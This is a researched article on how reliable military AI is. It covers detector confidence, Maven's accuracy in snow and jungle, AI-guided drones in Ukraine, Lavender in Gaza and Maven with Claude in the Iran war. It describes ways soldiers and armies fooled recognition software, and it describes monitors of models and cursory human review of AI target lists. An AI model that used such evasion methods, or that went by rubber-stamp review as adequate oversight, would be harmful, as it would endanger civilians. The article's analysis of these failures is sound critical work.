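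e⁵ / (e⁵ + e² + e¹) = 148.4 / 158.5 = 94%

When the software reports a launcher with 94% confidence, the figure means only that "launcher" scored far above the other two labels. Unless engineers have added a "none of these" option, the model has to divide 100% among the labels it has. An operator might hide every detection below 80% confidence, expecting to remove most of the mistakes. If the Air Force program attached about 90% confidence to each of its answers, that filter would have removed none of its mistakes.

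### The Marines and the cardboard box

*Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by former Pentagon policy analyst Paul Scharre, describes another well-known failure. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, was developing a robotic system to warn a squad when people approached. A squad of Marines walked around in front of the robot for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch it undetected.

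Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that all eight Marines who tried to evade the camera succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The training data had shown people walking, and none of these Marines looked like that.

The detector missed all eight Marines, which is informative even though the sample is small. A detector with a 31% chance of spotting each Marine, independently of the others, would miss all eight only about once in 20 trials. Its real chance against these tricks was therefore probably lower than 31%, although two Marines under one box hardly count as independent attempts. The exercise did not measure how often the detector spotted people who approached normally, nor did it test Scharre's plausible claim that a human would easily have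 seen through the tricks.

The date of the exercise is unclear. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider (*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023) that the system was an early prototype and that the next experiment exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment, but gave no figures. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do in 2023.

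### Maven from the desert to the snow

Maven's record covers several theatres of war, so it shows more about the effects of changing conditions than a single test can. The accuracy figures are for its recognition models. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes these models from the Maven Smart System, the platform that displays their detections alongside other data.

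Reports of the software's early performance disagree. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* says that a week into combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, describes a worse start in Somalia, where special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after it began to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong.

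Both figures could be true of the same software. If it examines footage containing 100 vehicles, marks 80 of them and also marks 100 bushes as vehicles, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its detections are wrong. Such software can still be useful. Kraus reports that during one raid, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

According to Manson, models that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green. In Ukraine in 2022, the models could not recognise tanks or objects in snow, or tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Maven team collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv. Contractors retrained the models on these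 images, and the scores began to recover. American officers were soon using Maven to pass the locations of possible targets to Ukrainian forces, with 267 passed on the busiest day.

Soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while the US military's Maven software was right about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow, according to 2024 Bloomberg figures summarised in *NYT*, an article for the Kyiv Independent (York, 2024). The summary gives no sample size. It also gives no score for soldiers in snow, so readers cannot tell whether snow widened the gap between soldiers and software. The gap would have grown from about 24 percentage points to 54 if soldiers' accuracy stayed at 84%, but narrowed to 20 if their accuracy fell to 50%.

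Manson says that Maven's developers struggled to test accuracy partly because they lacked a human baseline. They also objected to comparing the software with people, because it can search far more ground. CSIS cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. If 1,000 tanks were spread evenly across a set of images and analysts had time to view only 5% of the images, they would find 42 tanks at 84% accuracy. Software that searched every image but found only 30% of the tanks would find 300.

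The software will also mark many things that are not tanks, much as an error that was rare on any one flight became common across Patriot's 41,000 friendly flights. Somebody has to check each detection, and the software's advantage shrinks if the checks take long or people stop doing them properly. One officer Manson interviewed described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

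### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent official accounts give better evidence of speed than of accuracy. In May 2025 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that during an exercise one unit's targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). CSIS says the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since 2024 and credits it with a tenfold increase in the targets American forces could strike on the first day of the Iran war, but gives no accuracy figure for the recognition models.

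NGA now has formal criteria for evaluating image models and has accredited two, including one of Maven's, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Accreditation shows that a model met the agency's criteria, but outsiders cannot tell from it how often the model is wrong in snow.

Manson reports more mixed results. In 2023 the military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train models on them. By the summer of 2025, she says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), it could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the models sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. She told The Wire China that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with a single camera, ocean spray can interrupt tracking. She also says target recognition has not succeeded on the American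 autonomous drones she investigated, though she attributes this partly to bureaucratic infighting, late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to different drones.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, is more optimistic. Its *Sensing the Threat* (2026) says that earlier recognition software was sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain, which strengthened a belief that only people could interpret complex scenes. SCSP now considers computer vision technologically mature and blames institutions, data and procurement for its limited use. Its main examples are detecting changes and monitoring objects over time. Those tasks can be easier than Manson's, because software that compares today's image of an airfield with yesterday's has a familiar background, while a drone boat may have to identify an unfamiliar ship through spray. Steckler takes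 a position between the two, judging that current models detect predefined categories of military equipment reasonably well, but that the types of model usually fitted to drones have generally stopped improving on leading benchmarks.

### Fitting the software on a drone

Computers on the ground can analyse satellite images with large models, but a small drone's computer has to be light and shares a battery with the motors. Engineers therefore use models with fewer parameters, store those parameters less precisely or reduce the size of the images. Each of these changes can discard details that distinguish one vehicle from another.

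Steckler estimates that the best detectors for such small onboard computers, known as edge devices, perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. He does not name the models or the benchmark, or say whether he means a proportion or percentage points. A laboratory score of 60 would fall to 42 in the first case and to 30 in the second. Neither drop would be a measure of brittleness, because a small model could score lower in all conditions without losing any more than a large one when it snows.

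Better chips should reduce the gap, and Steckler notes that Russian and Ukrainian drones already carry Nvidia's Jetson processors. The problem is bigger for models that reason about a scene, because on a drone they take far longer to reach a decision than combat allows.

### Remedies and their limits

More varied training data can help. Near-vertical images of missiles would probably have improved the Air Force program, and retraining did improve Maven in Ukraine. But that retraining used images from a war that had already begun, and Manson points out that commanders most want the system's speed in the opening days. Researchers can generate artificial images from real ones to supply missing angles, though they still have to think of what is missing. Fixing one weakness can also create another. Steckler gives the example of driverless cars that, after training on crash data, swerved so aggressively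 that they crashed more often.

An enemy can also change what its equipment looks like. In July 2026, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* described Russian trucks repainted in patterns unlikely to appear in training data. Adding images of the repainted trucks to the training data would help only until the trucks were repainted again.

Adding a different type of sensor makes some deceptions harder, since paint that confuses a camera does not hide an engine's heat. As with the two Patriot batteries, the benefit depends on how independent the errors are. If they are fully independent, a camera and a heat sensor that each miss 40% of tanks will both miss only 16%, but smoke or a covering that blocks both sensors would raise that figure. Extra sensors also add weight and need power and computing, which a large vessel can accommodate more easily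 than a cheap drone.

Calibration aims to match a model's confidence to its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. One common method divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to percentages. With a constant of 3, the launcher's 94% in the earlier example falls to 61%. The label is still "launcher", so the model is no more accurate. Engineers choose the constant using images they already have, and a value that suits desert images may be wrong for snow.

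Engineers can make the software refuse to classify unfamiliar images rather than classify them with lower confidence. The software must then recognise that an image is unfamiliar, which the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) says AI models cannot do robustly. Gradual changes, such as dirt building up on a sensor, are also hard to detect. For attacks that degrade performance, the report recommends using separate software to monitor the model while it runs, and making the model fail on purpose during testing to check whether the monitor detects the failure.

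A move to a new theatre can overwhelm even a good monitor. Suppose the monitor rejects 80% of unfamiliar images and wrongly rejects 10% of familiar ones.

| Per 1,000 images | Familiar theatre | New theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | 50 | 900 |
| Images the monitor accepts | 865 | 270 |
| Unfamiliar images among those accepted | 10 (1%) | 180 (67%) |

In the new theatre, the monitor rejects nearly three-quarters of the images, and two-thirds of those it accepts are still unfamiliar. A stricter setting would let fewer unfamiliar images through but leave the commander with even less information. An analyst at headquarters can examine the rejected images, but a drone that has lost its radio link cannot refer them to anyone, so its designers must decide beforehand whether it should attack, keep searching or give up when the monitor rejects an image.

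## Drones with onboard guidance in Ukraine

Most attack drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from a camera in the nose. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, and both armies jam radio by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. Russian units place portable jammers beside valuable equipment. Each jammer covers a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, so a drone can fly normally for most of its journey and then lose contact with its pilot in the last few seconds, when steering matters most.

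This description comes from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar, who drew on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. Jamming is one of several problems she lists. Hills and buildings block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers interfere with Ukrainian drones. The signal can also lag by two or three seconds, while a truck doing 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres. Operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones have a success rate of only 10 to 15%, and that even highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%.

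Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone to a target a human has already chosen, even if the radio link fails on the way. It covers the final 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. At the longer end of that range, the pilot can choose the target before the drone reaches the jammer's radius and let the software steer the rest of the way.

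### From take-off to impact

Manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 is one of the most widely used of these systems. An attack with it goes as follows.

1. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, so that an enemy who captures the drone can't use its targeting function.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area by hand while the screen shows the signal quality. If jamming starts, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jammed zone.
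3. The pilot searches the video for a target and confirms it by eye. A human decides here what to attack.
4. The pilot locks the system on to the target. This is the human decision to attack, and the drone needs no further input after it.
5. The software flies the final approach. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the path slightly, for instance towards a tank's thinner armour.

Once the drone loses its link to the pilot, nobody can call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover 1,000 metres, long enough for an ambulance to pull up beside the target. It covers 100 metres in less than four seconds, when even a pilot with a perfect link could do little.

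The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated a similar product to CSIS. The pilot finds a truck in the video and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline. Tracking the truck this way is much easier than automatic target recognition because the software compares the truck with how it looked a fraction of a second earlier, in the same light and against the same snow, so training the software on snow matters less. The tracker can still fail if smoke hides the truck or another vehicle crosses in front.

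These drones are semi-autonomous weapons because a person selects the target. ZIR, another Ukrainian product, is closer to being an autonomous weapon. Its software detects targets by itself, can lock on from one kilometre, and can identify categories including tanks, infantry and civilian cars. Its makers want a drone that can find and attack targets without a pilot. Transformer notes that humans sometimes remain involved because of hardware limits and sometimes "just as a software choice".

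### What the 70–80% figure measures

In a CSIS report, Bondar writes that autonomous navigation raises the "target engagement success rate" from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These are the best-known figures on AI in this war, but the evidence for them is weak. Bondar writes that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed the numbers were right, but she doesn't say how many flights they cover, over what period, or in which units. Some companies in this field also sell the guidance systems, so they benefit from high figures.

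CSIS says guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but going from 10–20% to 70–80% is a 3.5- to eightfold increase. The difference may be because people counted from different starting points. In the invented example below, 60 of every 100 drones get close enough for the pilot to lock on.

| | By hand | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Drones launched | 100 | 100 |
| Close enough to lock on | 60 | 60 |
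| Reached the target | 15 | 45 |
| Success per launch | 15% | 45% |
| Success per drone close enough | 25% | 75% |

Guidance triples the success rate, whether the rate is measured across all drones launched or only those that got close enough to their targets. Comparing the 15% rate for all manually flown drones with the 75% rate for guided drones that got close enough mixes the two measures and gives a fivefold gain. CSIS does not say which drones its interviewees counted.

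The report also says that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. That implies an earlier success rate of 11 to 12%, which fits the other figures but probably comes from the same conversations. There was also no controlled comparison, and units may have saved their guided drones for good weather or easily visible targets.

Even so, guidance could plausibly improve success rates a lot, because it removes an obvious cause of failure. The size of the improvement depends on the pilot: for one who already succeeds 30–50% of the time, reaching 70–80% multiplies the success rate by 1.4 to 2.7. Part of the benefit is therefore that novices can do what only experts could do before, and CSIS says that training on the autonomous features can take as little as 30 minutes.

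A drone can also reach its target without destroying it. Operators expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit the tank or trench but may miss the weak spot. This may reconcile CSIS's figures with Transformer's report that the Bumblebee drone is less accurate than skilled humans, since guided drones could reach their targets more often than hand-flown ones but hit them in less vulnerable spots.

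Onboard guidance does not check whether the pilot has chosen a real target. Both armies use inflatable tanks and other decoys. If one in five of the objects pilots select is a decoy or a wreck, 100 hand-flown drones with a 15% success rate will hit 12 real targets and three false ones. With guidance that raises the success rate to 75%, they will hit 60 real targets and 15 false ones. The proportion of mistakes is the same, but there are five times as many. That increase matters much more if the false targets are civilian vans than if they are inflatable tanks.

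### American drones under jamming

Several American drones used in Ukraine were designed for a quieter radio environment. Skydio's X2 used fixed frequencies because the company had built it to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan against enemies who did little or no jamming. In 2022, as Skydio had warned, Russian jamming cut the drones' links and shortened their range. This was a case of distribution shift, though it affected a radio rather than a classifier.

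Anduril, an American defence start-up, had similar trouble with Altius, a drone that can scout or attack, and Ghost, a small unmanned helicopter. Ukraine's security service stopped using Altius in 2024 because the drones lost communication and missed their targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, citing the Wall Street Journal. Anduril says Altius hit a significant number of Russian targets. Both claims could be true, but outsiders can't calculate a success rate without the number of launches.

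The title of The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) comes from Anduril's own defence, which Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* sets out in detail. One Altius had fallen 2.4 kilometres out of control over an Air Force base in Florida, another had spiralled into the ground, and a Ghost X, the successor to Ghost, had gone into a spin in Germany in January 2025. Anduril replied that it runs thousands of tests a year and that it finds and fixes problems through such failures and through others like a software fault in its drone boats. A spokesperson told Reuters that the incidents were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests.

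That is a reasonable answer to the crashes in Florida and Germany, since a prototype that never crashes is probably not being tested very hard. It is a weaker answer to the failures in Ukraine, where soldiers were relying on the drones. Anduril concedes that Altius and Ghost struggled early in the war, under jamming that left many drones with hit rates of 10–15%. Ukrainian FPV pilots did no better, but their drones were far cheaper. Chomsky reports that around 100 Altius drones went to Ukraine in 2023 under a $40 million contract, or about $400,000 each if the contract covered nothing else. At a 15% hit rate, each hit would cost about $2.7 million.

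Anduril says its engineers then worked beside Ukrainian units and redesigned Ghost as Ghost X, which met new standards in Ukraine and in American government tests under jamming. It also says an Army brigade with Ghost X performed "300 percent more effectively" in training than units without it. That training result is weak evidence of how the aircraft copes with Russian jammers.

Shield AI's V-BAT, a larger reconnaissance drone, did better. The company's chief executive told GovExec (2024) that jammers had no effect on it when it flew within 1,000 metres of them that year, but sceptics in NATO and the United States insisted on a trial against the enemy. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces then launched a V-BAT from about 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it 95 kilometres further, where it found a battery of Russian air-defence missiles and sent back the coordinates for a successful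 rocket strike. The V-BAT's software could estimate the drone's position without satellite navigation. Ukraine ordered more than 200 of the company's drones.

The V-BAT could cope with jamming but was not reliable in other ways. V-BATs crashed more than 50 times in 18 months, according to Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a $13bn Silicon Valley military startup* (2026). Shield AI replied that "operational mishaps are common" for this kind of drone and that V-BATs had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. Even if all those hours had been flown within the 18 months, the drones would have crashed more than once every 360 hours on average.

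### The fibre-optic alternative

A growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a thin optical fibre that carries video and commands between the drone and its pilot. This leaves no radio link to jam, and hills cannot block the signal. Steckler describes this as a move away from autonomy, since the pilot stays in control until impact.

A fibre-optic cable helps avoid mistakes because the pilot can see an ambulance arrive and steer away, and because there is no trained model whose assumptions can turn out to be wrong. But the drone has to carry the fibre, which limits its range and can snag or break. The cable also doesn't help an unskilled pilot, so an army short of good pilots still has a reason to want terminal guidance, while one that has them may prefer the cable. The popularity of fibre suggests that many units wanted autonomy mainly to keep flying under jamming, and took a simpler solution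 when they found one.

### What is in use in 2026

Few of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance in 2024. That year the country built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 that had it. Steckler found that by August 2026 many first-person-view (FPV) drones used some AI, and The Fourth Law was selling guidance modules for $300 per drone. But Steckler judges that most FPV drones are still only as effective as their pilots.

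| Function | State of use | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | In serial production and at the front | Choose the target and lock on |
| Navigation without satellites | In use, mainly on larger and higher-flying drones | Plan the mission |
| Automatic target recognition | In use on some drones | Confirm the target |
| Swarms | Immature | At least one pilot controls the group |

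Long-range drones automate the route more than the final approach. To reach targets deep inside Russia, a drone may follow a route of more than 1,000 waypoints, comparing its camera's view with stored satellite and terrain data. The Lyutyi, reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian refineries, flies parts of its route by itself, but its final approach is mainly manual. Stored maps remain useful because terrain changes slowly, but an operator preparing to hit a refinery has to allow for wind and for pipes in the way.

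Bad weather still hampers all of these drones. In October and November 2025, Ukrainian soldiers said that cloud and rain limited their flights near Pokrovsk and let more Russian troops get through at a time, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*.

Swarms, in which drones share information and coordinate their actions, have made less progress than their publicity suggests. CSIS found only small experiments in early 2025. In January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated", and he had little reason to understate it because his company is trying to build fully autonomous drones. Drones in a swarm also have to communicate, and an enemy can jam their signals, a problem that terminal guidance avoids.

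Evidence that drones choose their own targets is scarce. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged that drones with machine vision could not distinguish targets independently. Steckler wrote 14 months later that all unmanned systems still needed at least one pilot. The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* discusses a possible exception, Bondar's claim that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. Even if she is right, a single case is far from mass use.

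### Combat as a substitute for testing

Ukraine's experience has encouraged the view that armies should test less and field sooner. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the US Army War College, argues that developers who aim for speed, low cost and proof in battle produce more lethal weapons than those who aim to satisfy compliance measures. Its evidence includes about 2,800 recorded strikes, often on equipment worth millions of dollars, by Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition that costs $30,000 to $35,000. The number of recorded strikes can't give a success rate without a count of the launches that went unrecorded.

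The speed at which Ukrainian teams revise their models provides better support. Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon. Its engineers then retrain the model and update every station remotely. The Ministry of Defence's Avengers team began in 2022 by training models on footage from roadside cameras. Those models became much less useful when Russian forces left northern Ukraine and stopped driving freely along the roads, so the team switched to drone footage. A peacetime test programme could not have supplied that footage, and a slow one would have delivered models for a phase of the war that had already ended.

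The Avengers team still tests its models on a separate set of images, which includes tanks under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. The V-BAT faced seven jammers on a range before it flew over the front. In both cases, the engineers learned from combat what to test for.

How well the method transfers to other weapons depends partly on how often they are used. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses, an army needs to use a weapon about 3,000 times. Ukraine made more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, over 4,000 a day, so even rare faults should soon appear. Patriot batteries engaged nine missiles in 30 days in 2003, a rate at which 3,000 engagements would take 27 years.

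The harm done by each failure also matters. Anduril quotes the view that "an 85 percent solution" today beats a perfect one that arrives too late. That is often true for an expendable drone, because a failure wastes the drone and the operator can try again with another. For an air-defence system surrounded by friendly aircraft, even a far smaller error rate would be disastrous, because shooting one down can't be undone.

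Engineers also need feedback about failures, some of which are hard to detect or explain. A unit can easily tell when a drone misses a tank, because the tank drives away. But if a drone hits a civilian car that the pilot took for a military one, the unit may record a success, and retraining on that record would teach the model to repeat the mistake. When a drone is lost under jamming, there may be no evidence of whether the radio, the pilot or the battery failed.

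Countries preparing for a future war have no combat feedback from it, and CSIS advises those without battlefield data to start building datasets well in advance. According to *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025), most commercial firms have no access to ranges where they can refine their products under realistic conditions. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, wants to change that. Such ranges would probably have exposed the problem with the X2's fixed frequencies before the war in Ukraine, though they can reproduce only known kinds of jamming.

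## Target recommendation software in Gaza and Iran

A pilot in Ukraine chooses the target before the drone's software takes over. In Gaza from 2023 and in Iran in 2026, software instead helped intelligence officers decide what to attack, and people then approved the strikes. The main protection against a wrong recommendation is therefore the person who reviews it.

### From data to strike

Armies differ in the details, but a target usually goes through six steps, and an error can enter at any of them.

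1. Satellites, drones, phone intercepts and informants supply data. Some of it is old, and some concerns the wrong person.
2. Analysts turn the data into records, such as coordinates labelled "ammunition store" or a phone number attached to a fighter's name. A correct record becomes wrong when the store closes or the phone changes hands.
3. Software searches the records and images and produces a list of possible targets. A model may misclassify some of them, and whoever sets the cut-off score decides how many doubtful cases reach the list.
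4. Staff or software match each target with a weapon. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, says in Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) that a language model can now note which aircraft are in range and recommend one.
5. A person reviews the target and approves or rejects it, perhaps in a hurry.
6. After the strike, analysts assess what it hit. If they skip this step, the faulty record stays in use.

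Errors from the second step are hard to catch because everything after it can work correctly. The software displays the record accurately, and the missile hits the coordinates it was given. A reviewer who checks the software's output against the same database will find that they match, but this match is no better evidence than the second Patriot battery's report was in 2003.

### Lavender and the Gospel

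*‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), described a system that the Israeli military had used to identify people to kill in Gaza. The Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call ran the article, which drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. +972 Magazine (2024) identified the officers only by initials. The two publications also shared the accounts with The Guardian, as Fortune (2024) noted.

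According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers had trained it on data about known members, and it looked for the same features in other people. A 2021 book by the officer who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, gives sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often as examples of useful features. At its peak, Lavender flagged as many as 37,000 people, +972 Magazine reported. The number varied with the minimum score the army used to flag someone.

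The officers said the army had checked several hundred flagged people by hand, found that about 90% were militants, and then authorised wide use of the list. If the same 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people on the list, 3,700 of them were not militants. The error rate among everyone scored could still be low, because Gaza had more than two million inhabitants and the software would have wrongly flagged about one non-militant in 600. Rare errors added up in the same way across the friendly flights over Iraq in 2003.

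The 10% figure also depends on who counts as a militant. One officer said the team that trained Lavender had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers, who do rescue and firefighting, in the training data. A model trained this way learns to associate rescue workers' calls and movements with militants, and it will flag other people who work for the same government. If the officers who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted flagged rescue workers as correct, and the true error rate would be above 10%.

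Other mistakes came from the data about each person. Abraham's sources mentioned people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. The war probably made these mistakes more common, because families fleeing their homes share and replace phones. Habits that were suspicious in peacetime become ordinary, and the model's training data would no longer fit the population it was scoring. Nobody has published measurements of Lavender's accuracy before and after the displacement, so the size of this effect is unknown.

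According to the officers, human review removed few of these errors. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source told Abraham that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

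The armed groups' fighters are men, so checking that a target is male catches women flagged by mistake but not men. Suppose that a third of the 3,700 people wrongly flagged were women. The check would remove 1,233 names and leave 2,467 mistakes among 35,767 people, so the error rate would fall from 10% to about 7%.

The consequences of each mistake depended on two other systems and on the army's rules. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings rather than people as targets. The Conversation cites +972's earlier report that it generates targets "almost automatically". The Conversation also describes a system called Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when a person on Lavender's list came home, often to his family. An attack then would probably kill relatives even if Lavender had identified the man correctly, and would kill a whole innocent family if it had not. The army's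 rules, not the software, set how many civilian deaths commanders would accept. Abraham describes those rules as permissive, and they would have made any method of choosing targets more lethal.

In statements to +972 and The Guardian, the Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence sources to give analysts current information about members of armed groups, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It said its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the conditions of international law and the military's own restrictions. It had described the Gospel similarly on its website in November 2023, saying that a human analyst compares the system's recommendations with their own identification of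 the target.

Neither side has published the evidence that would settle the dispute. Outsiders have not seen the sample behind the 90% figure or any log of how long officers spent on each target, and the six sources remain anonymous. The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. In both, software combines intelligence on suspected militants, and a person must approve each attack. Both could also be accurate about the review, because a directive can require an independent examination and officers under pressure can still spend 20 seconds on it. The accounts conflict on whether the software scored people. But even if Lavender was only a database, as the military says, it could have passed on old or wrong records.

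### The Maven Smart System in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, whose recognition models had struggled in snow and jungle. By 2026 Maven also included Claude, Anthropic's large language model, which is trained on text and can summarise or draft reports. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

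An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Steckler that the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Claude had simplified the operators' work. Steckler also reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, an average of 342 a day.

Processing a target is evidently different from striking it. At 5,000 a day, the military could have processed 190,000 targets in 38 days, nearly 15 times the number it struck. Even the earlier rate of 1,000 a day would have supplied almost three times the number struck. The official's figures may describe the system's peak rate, or may include targets that people later rejected. By these figures, software no longer limited the average pace of the bombing, so something else did, such as the supply of aircraft and missiles.

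The pace also fell. American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is about 458 a day. They hit the remaining 7,500 or so over the next 26 days, about 288 a day. Faster processing therefore mattered most at the start, when commanders wanted many targets at once. The Decoder reports that Maven with Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

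These figures don't measure accuracy or what the strikes achieved. If planners process 5,000 targets in a day and 2% are wrong, they process 100 wrong targets, but the reported speed is the same. Steckler judges that the bombing has struggled to produce favourable results, and compares its statistics with the counts of sorties and bombs that made American progress in Vietnam look better than it was. In November 2026 President Trump was considering new strikes to stop Iran rebuilding its nuclear and missile programmes, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a summary of The Atlantic's reporting by the Russian outlet 72news.ru. This suggests that the 13,000 strikes had not ended those programmes.

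### How long a person has for each target

The time available to review each target depends on the number of targets, the number of reviewers and the length of their shifts:

seconds per target = reviewers × hours worked × 3,600 ÷ targets per day

The Pentagon has not said how many people review Maven's recommendations, so the table uses two assumptions, a single reviewer's post staffed around the clock and a team of 20 people who each work 12 hours. Twenty is the size of the Army corps team that used Maven for targeting. Both assumptions are generous because they have reviewers taking no breaks and doing nothing else. The last column gives the number of people needed, on 12-hour shifts, to spend half an hour on each target.

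| Targets per day | One post, 24 hours | 20 people, 12 hours each | People needed for 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes | 5 |
| 342 (average struck in Iran) | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 15 |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 42 |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 3 minutes | 209 |

If a single post reviews 5,000 targets a day, it has less time for each than Lavender's reviewers reportedly had. If 20 people review only the targets that American forces struck, they have time for a serious check. The Pentagon has also not explained whether people review every target the software processes or only those that commanders intend to hit, so it is unclear which row applies. If two people must check each target separately, the time available for each check halves.

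A longer review helps only if the reviewer uses the time to check new information. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. That proposal concerns weapons that fire by themselves, but the officers in Gaza reportedly had 20 seconds and still described themselves as a rubber stamp.

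Planners can also gain time by reviewing targets before a war begins. American officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and added hundreds more in the weeks before the attack. Early preparation gives analysts months for each target instead of minutes, but a record they complete years in advance may be out of date by the time it is used.

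### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, puts the death toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error for children this century.

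Counts of the dead differ. In April the prosecutor in Minab counted 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission used a figure of at least 156, according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (YAC News, 2026).

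The building had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Washington Post found from satellite images that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The American target database still listed the site as a naval facility. In March, the US military's preliminary findings traced the coordinates to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using such data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

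In 2019, an American analyst flagged the change in an intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Colleagues reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the record. The Decoder also cites the New York Times' finding that planners used seven-year-old images. These would date from about 2019, when the entrances and the play area already existed. A careful look at them might have identified a school, so their age can't be the whole explanation.

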